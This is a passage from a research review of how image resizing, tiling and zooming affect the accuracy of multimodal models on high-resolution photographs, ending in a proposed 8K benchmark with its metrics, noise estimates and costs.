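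Splitting photographs into up to nine tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. Gemini's ultra high resolution setting, which doubles the number of tokens, raised accuracy by only 5.5 points for Flash-Lite and 3.7 for Flash.

Sol's rise from 50.7% to 83.7% has a different cause. OpenAI's service rejected 215 of the 601 photographs when they were sent whole, including 144 of the 150 from HR-Bench, and Sol answered 79.0% of the remaining questions correctly. When Vohra and Xu tiled only the rejected photographs and sent the rest whole, Sol scored 83.0%. About 32 of the 33 points it gained therefore came from avoiding rejections, and tiling the accepted photographs added almost nothing. The same was true of Luna.

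A user whose photograph is rejected gets an error message and can shrink or tile the photograph. Silent shrinking is harder to notice because the model may still give a normal-looking answer.

The two-step zoom did about as well as tiles on most models, with about 40% as many image tokens. It beat nine tiles by 4.5 points on Luna (95% interval 1.5 to 7.5), which is probably not due to chance, though its lead on the Gemini models could be. It did particularly well on satellite and aerial images, where it raised Flash's score from 61.5% to 79.2%. But the method depends on the model choosing a usable region, and Flash-Lite returned a valid one for only 87% of the questions. For the rest, the second call sent the whole photograph again.

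### Why tiles help when Claude receives the whole photograph

Tiles raised accuracy by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet even on the 304 photographs that Claude received at full size. On the 297 that Anthropic's software shrank, the gains were 16.8 and 17.2 points. By this count, about two fifths of Haiku's overall improvement and a quarter of Sonnet's came from photographs that were not shrunk.

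A small object fills a larger share of a tile than of the whole photograph, and Vohra and Xu suggest that this is why tiles help. But Anthropic's software doesn't enlarge small images, so the object covers about the same number of pixels in a tile as in a photograph that arrives whole. The benefit must come from something else, such as the object appearing twice or being processed with less of the scene around it.

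Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated these possibilities in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They collected 2,753 cases in which a model answered wrongly from the whole image but correctly after also seeing a crop of the right region. They then replaced the crop with cheaper second looks:

1. The model received the tokens it had already computed for that region again.
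2. It received the region without its background, or as a separate image with no enlargement.
3. It received an enlarged copy of the pixels it already had.

A fix counted only if making the same change to a random region didn't also correct the answer. When the first image had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the source, enlarging the pixels the model already had corrected 47% to 73% of the errors, compared with 1% to 3% for a random region. Corrections often required no new detail from the source, although such detail was necessary more often for text than for objects.

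Near full resolution, even the versions without enlargement fixed most of the errors on V\*Bench. When two Qwen models received the photographs at full size, a crop added no pixels but still raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points. This resembles Claude's gain from tiles, but Ge and colleagues always supplied the correct region, while Claude had to find the object among the tiles. Sol gained almost nothing from tiles on photographs it had received whole, which is another reason for caution.

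### What models answer when they miss the detail

Vohra and Xu next looked at questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but wrongly with the photograph as sent. They call this lost detail. The table shows what the Claude and Gemini models answered from the photograph as sent.

| Share of these cases (%) | Haiku | Sonnet | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "not enough detail to tell" | 53 | 49 | 52 | 57 |
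| Wrong answer, confidence below 70 | 38 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, confidence 70 or more | 9 | 5 | 48 | 43 |

About half the time, each of the four models reported that it couldn't tell. The models also wrote a confidence from 0 to 100 alongside their answers. When they chose an answer, Claude's confidence was usually low and Gemini's never was. A confidence of 70 may not mean the same thing for models from different vendors.

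"Lost detail" is also too strong a term for some of these cases. Claude received many of the photographs at full resolution, so it answered wrongly even though the detail was available. Other cases may be due to chance, since Vohra and Xu collected only one answer per question with each method. Each model also showed the reverse pattern on 8 to 37 questions, which it answered correctly with the whole photograph but incorrectly with tiles.

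A model that expressed low confidence in every reply would look excellent in the table, so a better test is whether its low-confidence replies help decide when to tile. Vohra and Xu calculated the results of tiling a photograph only after such a reply. Haiku would score 72.4% and Sonnet 82.9%, both within 1.4 points of their scores with every photograph tiled, while using 62% to 70% of the image tokens. Claude's low-confidence replies are therefore useful, though some are false alarms. Under the same policy, Gemini would score 2.7 to 3.7 points lower than with every photograph tiled.

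The Gemini models were much more cautious in the eye exam. When the code was less than half the readable size, they reported reading it or gave a confidence of 70 or more in at most 14% of cases. Multiple-choice questions may encourage overconfidence because they always offer a plausible answer. The exam also showed that confidence scores can mislead unless the answers are checked too. Sonnet and Sol gave high confidence in 98% of these cases, but for the correct answer that the code was unreadable.

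### Why the check based on detail size failed

Vohra and Xu designed a check to predict which photographs needed tiles before sending them. It uses the photograph's size, the service's resizing rule and the model's readable size to calculate whether a detail 16 pixels tall would still be readable after resizing. They hoped the check would come within two points of tiling everything while using at most 60% of the tokens, but it met this target for none of the six models that received tiles.

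On an 8K photograph, the Claude and Gemini models have readable sizes of at most about 14 pixels, so the check almost always predicted that a 16-pixel detail would be readable. It sent at least 96% of the photographs whole and scored 11 to 14 points below tiling. When the check assumed an 8-pixel detail instead, it recovered about half the gain from tiling for both Claude models and Flash-Lite, and a quarter for Flash.

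A smaller number doesn't fix the basic problem, which is that the readable size was measured on sharp black text with a red ring around it, and marks the height at which a model still fails half the time. Recognising what a person is holding in a crowded street takes more pixels. The typical target in V\*Bench is 36 pixels across its shorter side, more than twice the check's 16, and tiles still raised accuracy on V\*Bench by 8 to 18 points. The check also measures only damage from shrinking, so it can't predict the gains from tiles on photographs that Claude receives at full size.

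*The Last Visible Pixel* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) also supports the distinction between seeing a detail and using it. It tested models on letters, shapes and objects between 4 and 48 pixels in size on a 448-pixel canvas. Recognition stopped improving at around 12 pixels, but models remained unreliable at counting the targets or putting them in order, even at larger sizes.

### How many tokens a small object needs

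Shi and colleagues propose a stricter threshold, which they tested by asking models to find every copy of a symbol in an image. They measure an object by the number of tokens it covers along one side,

S = m × s / t,

where m is the object's size in source pixels, s is the factor by which the software resizes the image and t is the width of a token in received pixels. They recommend an S of at least 1.5, because every model they tested found half the targets at some lower value. For Claude, that means 42 received pixels. The eye exam's readable sizes for Claude correspond to between 0.12 and 0.17 of a token, about a tenth of that. Even a 36-pixel object in a photograph that Claude receives whole covers only 1.3 tokens per side.

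They split images so that each target reached this size, and tested five models on architectural drawings and floor plans. The share of symbols found rose significantly in five of the ten combinations of model and image type. On the architectural drawings, it rose from 62% to 90% for Gemini 3.8 and from 85% to 98% for the newer Gemini 4. GPT-6.1 already found 97% without splitting, which left little room for improvement. The split images used 3.1 to 8.6 times as many tokens as the unsplit ones.

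Splitting an image can also make results worse if the software rescales it first. One common method shrinks or enlarges a drawing until its symbols are 44 pixels wide, then cuts it into tiles. On a drawing of 2,489 by 1,301 pixels, this shrank symbols that were already large enough, and GPT-5.4 found 75% of them instead of all of them. Shi and colleagues prove that splitting can't lower the expected number of targets found if no piece shrinks the targets more than the whole image does and neighbouring pieces overlap by the size of one target. The proof also makes the strong assumptions that a model never does worse with more tokens per object or with less content around the object.

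GPT-5.6's results contradicted the assumption about tokens, because the model did worse on larger versions of the same images. On 14 large drawings, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89 when the researchers shrank the drawings to 1,600 pixels on the long side. The score fell to 0.33 when they used OpenAI's high-resolution mode, which gave each symbol more tokens. The task requires the model to locate each symbol to within half the symbol's size, so some of the errors may be in the coordinates rather than in recognition.

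The amount of content in one request also affects how much a model finds. When Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles into one call without shrinking the symbols, GPT-5.6 found 47% of the symbols, compared with 77% when each tile had its own call. Vohra and Xu sent all the tiles of a photograph together, so separate calls might have produced larger gains, though they would then have had to combine the answers.

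No way of splitting avoids the cost of showing a whole photograph in detail. An object that covers S tokens on each side takes up S² tokens, and a photograph W pixels wide and H pixels high has room for WH/m² objects of that size. Covering all of it therefore takes at least

S² × WH/m² tokens.

For 20-pixel objects in an 8K photograph, an S of 1.5 requires about 187,000 tokens, or 39 times Claude's limit for one image. Better models can work with fewer tokens per object. On simple test images, Gemini 3.8 needed an S of 0.76 to reach 90% recall and precision, while Gemini 4 needed 0.29, which reduces the minimum number of tokens to about a seventh.

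## What the metrics measure, and a test for ultra-high resolution

Changing only the metric can reverse the order of two models in a robustness ranking. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2-VL-2B swapped places when Schild and de Melo compared ACE with AUSC. The table shows what each metric holds constant, which images it counts, how it handles guessing and what it misses.

| Metric | What stays the same | What it counts | Chance | What it misses |
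|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at each size | Picture and question | All images | No correction | New right answers that hide lost ones |
| Average precision by object size | Picture and labelled objects | Objects in one size range, plus false detections | No correction | Whether objects went undetected or detections were false |
| Relative robustness | Picture and received resolution | All images | Too high near chance; the corrected version allows for guessing only at full resolution | How accurate the model is |
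| Rank correlation | Picture and question | All images | No correction | How much accuracy changes |
| ACE and RCE | Picture and question | All images | No correction | Whether accuracy rose or fell |
| AUSC | Picture content | Answers right at the original size | Lucky guesses become losses | Newly right answers |
| PVS | Picture content | Answers wrong at the original size | Lucky guesses become corrections | Lost right answers |
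| Flip rates | Picture and question | All images | No correction | Whether the resize caused the change |
| Excess flip rate | Picture, to within one pixel | All pairs | Control pairs remove most of it | Effects of large changes in size |
| Success rate for two-meaning images | Picture, before shrinking | Probably images whose large version got the intended label | No correction | Whether people's answers change too |
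| MSE90 | Network type and training method | Images right before the attack | No correction | Ordinary accuracy |
| Readable size | Text, label and red ring | All codes | Guessing almost impossible | Objects in cluttered scenes |

Only the last metric and the excess flip rate properly account for guessing. Schild and de Melo also warn that AUSC and PVS can compare models tested on the same questions but are not absolute measures, and the same is true of nearly every metric in the table. They recommend at least 75 questions that the model gets right at the original size and 75 that it gets wrong. That minimum is low, because with 75 questions a retained share of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points.

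### One pair of models, two rankings

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly at the original image size. At each of three other sizes, model A loses 15 of those correct answers and gains 15 new ones, so it still scores 60. Model B gains none and scores 57, 54 and 51.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0 | 0.09 | A |
| RCE | 0 | 0.16 | A |
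| Accuracy at the worst size | 60% | 51% | A |
| AUSC | 0.75 | 0.90 | B |
| PVS | 0.375 | 0 | B |

ACE here includes the original size, so model B's three drops of 0.03 add up to 0.09. Model A keeps 45 of its 60 right answers each time, so its AUSC is 0.75. Model B keeps 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 of its right answers, so its AUSC is (0.925 + 0.875)/2 = 0.90. Model A corrects 15 of its 40 wrong answers, so its PVS is 15/40, or 0.375.

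Rank correlation gives even stranger results. If the three other sizes are progressively smaller, model B gets a perfect correlation of 1 because its accuracy rises with each increase in size. Model A's rank correlation is undefined because its accuracy never changes.

Model A is the better choice for getting the most right answers at every size, and model B is better when the answer about a particular photograph needs to stay the same after resizing.

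None of these scores establishes that resolution caused model A's changes. If A also loses 15 answers and gains 15 when it receives the same pictures again, resizing has made no measurable difference and the model is simply unstable. If its answers to unchanged pictures never vary, resizing costs it a quarter of its right answers. AUSC is 0.75 in both cases. A repeat run separates them:

excess loss = share of right answers lost at the new size − share lost on a repeat at the old size.

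Model A's excess loss is 0 in the first case and 25% in the second. If model B's answers don't vary between runs, its excess loss is 5%, 10% and 15% at the three sizes.

### What causes the failures

The failures in these studies have at least five causes, and most of the metrics can't tell them apart.

Lost detail, the most obvious cause of errors, explains fewer of them than one might expect. When the first image had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the source, 23% to 50% of the errors that Ge and colleagues could correct with a close-up needed new pixels from the source, depending on the test set. The share was 12% to 23% when the first image had a quarter as many pixels as the source.

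Many of the other errors disappeared when Ge's team enlarged pixels the model had already received, which suggests that the objects had been too small. Classifiers and detectors also make more errors when objects are larger or smaller than those in their training data. The multimodal models may have a slightly different problem, though, because enlarging an object also increases the number of tokens that represent it.

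Resampling artefacts usually do less harm. Changing the resizing library lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about one percentage point, although an attacker can exploit a poor resizer to replace the whole picture the model receives. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* provides the best evidence that token layout matters, because it gave models the same image with two different arrangements of tiles or tokens. Deliberate perturbations are a separate risk, because they require an attacker and accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't show how well a model withstands them.

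Shrinking a photograph can involve the first four causes at once. Schild and de Melo try to identify the cause from the pattern of right and wrong answers as an image grows. If answers are right up to the model's token limit and wrong above it, they suspect lost detail. If answers alternate between right and wrong, they suspect patch boundaries or a change in how much detail each token holds.

This works only if the answers are fairly stable. Suppose a model makes a fresh guess at a four-option question at every size, and its first guess is lucky. Its answers at the next three sizes will form a clean threshold, with no right answer after the first wrong one and a wrong answer at the largest size, with probability

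27/64 + 9/64 + 3/64 = 39/64, or 61%.

The pattern for a single question is therefore weak evidence. The position of the threshold is stronger evidence, because lost detail should cause failures at the same received resolution across many questions.

Other errors have little to do with resolution. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 open models on four benchmarks, with images resized to between 224 pixels and 8K. It grouped the models into five series and calculated each series' average accuracy on each question, across all model and image sizes. For 30.7% of the series-question pairs, the average was below 20%, no better than guessing. The paper describes about a third of questions as answered wrongly at every size, which overstates the result because an average below 20% allows some right answers. Such questions are still nearly useless for measuring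 resolution robustness, since a model has few right answers to lose.

### A proposed test for 8K photographs

The design below is a synthesis. Most of its parts come from the studies above, but none of those studies combined them.

The test uses 300 photographs captured at 7680 by 4320 pixels (8K), each with a four-option question about one small object. Photographs from 4K upwards would also work, but an 8K photograph exceeds the default limit of every service that Vohra and Xu tested. Enlarged pictures don't qualify because their extra detail wasn't captured from the scene.

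Three people answer each question using the original photograph, and three others use a copy 960 pixels wide. A question stays in the test if everyone with the original answers correctly and at most one person with the small copy does. Researchers also give the questions to language models without the pictures and remove any that the models answer too often. They then test a few vision models to identify questions that no model can answer even from a close-up.

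When a question depends on fine detail, shrinking the image can remove the answer. A model may then fail on the small copy even if it has no vulnerability to high resolution. For these questions, the test should use a small crop that keeps the detail.

| Version | Width in pixels | Detail on the object | Surrounding scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close crop | 960 | Full | Little |
| Wider crops | 1,920 and 3,840 | Full | More |
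| Whole photograph | 7,680 | Full | All |
| Shrunken copies | 3,840, 1,920 and 960 | Less at each step | All |
| Close crop on a blank canvas | 7,680 | Full | Little |

The main comparison is between the close crop and the whole photograph. The object has the same pixels in both, so if a model answers correctly only from the crop, the problem is the larger image or how the software prepares it. If the model also fails on the blank canvas, clutter isn't the main reason. The shrunken copies show how much detail the model needs when the whole scene is present.

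The object should appear at varied positions within the crops, because the models in Schild and de Melo's study did better with centred content. All versions should have the same JPEG quality. Vohra and Xu had to recompress 89 of their largest files to get them below 20 megabytes, which can make compression vary with image size.

Researchers should shrink the copies themselves with area averaging and record the software version. They should also record the resolution the model receives, which can differ from the file's. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of visual tokens grew substantially with image size for the Qwen models but changed little for InternVL. A flat curve for InternVL could therefore mean only that the model received nearly the same number of tokens at every size. With open models, researchers can save the image that reaches the network. With commercial services, they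 can calculate its size from the published rules and check the result against the tokens billed, as Vohra and Xu did.

The test should report results separately for each range of object size, such as below 24 source pixels, 24 to 48, and above 48. Questions about the larger objects will probably need to be about lettering or markings, because people can often still recognise a colour in the 960-pixel copy. For each object, the published data should give the source size, the received size and the number of tokens it covers along each side.

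The effect of tile borders should be tested separately. Shi and colleagues found that cutting an image into four tiles without overlap split 9% to 19% of their targets. For 100 of the questions, researchers can shift the crop window twice by a similar distance, once so that a border crosses the object and once so that the object stays inside a tile. Comparing the results separates the effect of the border from the effect of the shift. Researchers need to know where the borders are, which is possible with open models or when they cut the tiles themselves.

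A rejected photograph is a different failure from a wrong answer, so the results should count rejections separately. Counting them as wrong answers made GPT-6.1 Sol look much weaker than it was on the photographs the service accepted.

Each question also needs a "not enough detail to tell" option and a request for a confidence score. That option is usually the correct response for the 960-pixel copies, because people couldn't answer from them either. The important cases are questions the model answers correctly from the close crop but not from the whole photograph. The results should give the share of these that the model gets confidently wrong and, for comparison, its usual confidence when it is right.

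Multiple-choice answers also don't need a second model to mark them. Schild and de Melo used GPT-5-nano to mark answers that simple software couldn't check, and it agreed with people on more than 97% of a sample of 500. That is good for measuring accuracy, but an error rate of up to 3% matters when the best model in their test changed only 8.6% of answers from right to wrong.

### Measuring the noise

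The researchers should send the model the close crop and the whole photograph three times each, shuffling the answer options every time so that it can't repeat a lucky guess by favouring one letter.

*DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how well models count, used three repeats to find its smallest meaningful difference. The standard deviation between runs, σ, was 0.70 percentage points, and two single runs counted as different only if the gap was at least

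1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 1.9 points.

The standard deviation for each combination of model and test condition ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3. These are rough estimates because each comes from only three runs. If all 18 combinations had been equally noisy, chance alone would typically have produced about a ninefold range, and the observed range was thirteenfold. But Kimi K3 was the noisiest model in every condition, so some of the difference is probably real.

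Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, doesn't guarantee identical results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each set-up ten times and found that scores still varied at this setting, sometimes more than with random sampling. Those tests used AI agents that completed tasks in many steps, so an early difference could grow. Answers to a single question about a picture may vary less. In the reading test, Vohra and Xu sent a tenth of their images to the same model twice, and it returned the same code 84% to 100% of the time.

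Repeated runs don't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times, and the standard deviation was below 0.5 points on all five tasks. The paper warns against using this figure to compare models, because a different sample of questions could change the scores much more. The proposed test therefore also needs confidence intervals that treat all versions of a question as one unit.

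### Perturbations

Deliberate perturbations need a separate test on open models, since the usual attacks require a copy of the network. The test should use the same weights at every image size. Researchers should save each altered image as an ordinary file and run it through the normal preprocessing, which removes changes too small to survive rounding or resizing.

The results should give the largest pixel change, the MSE and the Euclidean length, because a larger image can be easier to attack by one measure and harder by another. They should also include accuracy under attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues calculate this as

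accuracy under attack = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and an attack makes half of those correct answers wrong, its accuracy under attack is 45%. This figure includes the errors that MSE90 leaves out.

### Which numbers to publish

The results should start with a curve of accuracy against received resolution, with separate lines for the crops and the shrunken copies. Averaging the two would combine a model's need for detail with its difficulty in handling a large scene. Beside the curve, the results should show what share of the answers the model got right on the close crop it also gets right on the whole photograph, and what share it gets right again on a repeat of the crop. If a model keeps 80% on the whole photograph and 94% on the repeat, the excess loss is 14 percentage points.

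A model's score at its worst image size matters to anyone who can't control what users upload, but picking the lowest of several noisy scores makes the model look worse than it is. If a model were equally accurate on all seven versions without a blank canvas and its scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest would be about 2.7 points below the average. Researchers should find the worst size in one run, then publish the score from a new run at that size.

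Readable size adds a figure that users can apply to their own photographs, such as the height of the letters on a number plate. It overestimates how well models handle other small objects, so it can't replace the question scores.

Combining these numbers into a single score would require deciding how many lost answers are worth one pixel of readable size, or how much a confident error matters compared with a rejection. A hospital and a photo-sharing company could reasonably choose different weights, and each can apply its own if the numbers are reported separately.

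### What a modest version would cost

| Part | Calculation | Calls per model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight versions of each picture | 300 × 8 | 2,400 |
| Two extra runs of the close crop and whole photograph | 300 × 2 × 2 | 1,200 |
| Tile borders | 100 × 2 | 200 |
| Reading test | 10 text sizes × 4 canvases × 20 codes | 800 |
| Total | | 4,600 |

The proposed test would take 27,600 calls for six models, or 4,600 per model. At Claude's limit of 4,784 tokens per image, it would use at most 22 million image tokens per model. Res-Bench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 14,400 combinations of picture and size for each model. Zhao and colleagues ran 536,781 evaluations, or about 20,600 per model.

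Finding suitable questions would probably be harder than running the models. Screening takes six human answers per question, or 1,800 for the final 300, plus those for every question that fails. The perturbation test also takes a lot of computation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues allowed their attack up to 5,000 steps per picture, so testing 100 pictures at three sizes could require 1.5 million gradient calculations. A smaller version might omit this test.

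With 300 questions, the test can detect only fairly large effects. If moving from the crop to the whole photograph turned 10% of all answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by 5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 points. For one object-size range with 100 questions, the margin would be about 7.5 points, too wide to confirm the same fall.

### Systems that use only one size

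Many deployed systems receive every image at the same size, so their owners may reasonably see no need to test others. A factory with a fixed camera gains nothing from knowing how its model handles an 8K photograph. Touvron and colleagues also showed with FixRes that adapting a model to one size can improve it. Buyers shouldn't reject a model for failing at a size it will never receive.

However, even with a fixed input size, objects can vary in size in the original photographs, as with the distant birds of prey described earlier. The resizing can also change when engineers update a library or move a model to a new device. With commercial services, switching models can change it too, since newer Claude models accept larger images than older ones.

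The owner of a system that uses only one image size can reasonably skip most of the curve and test only the close crop and the image as the system normally receives it. Running each test three times takes 1,800 calls for 300 questions. The owner should still separate the results by object size and repeat the test whenever the camera, resizing software or model changes.
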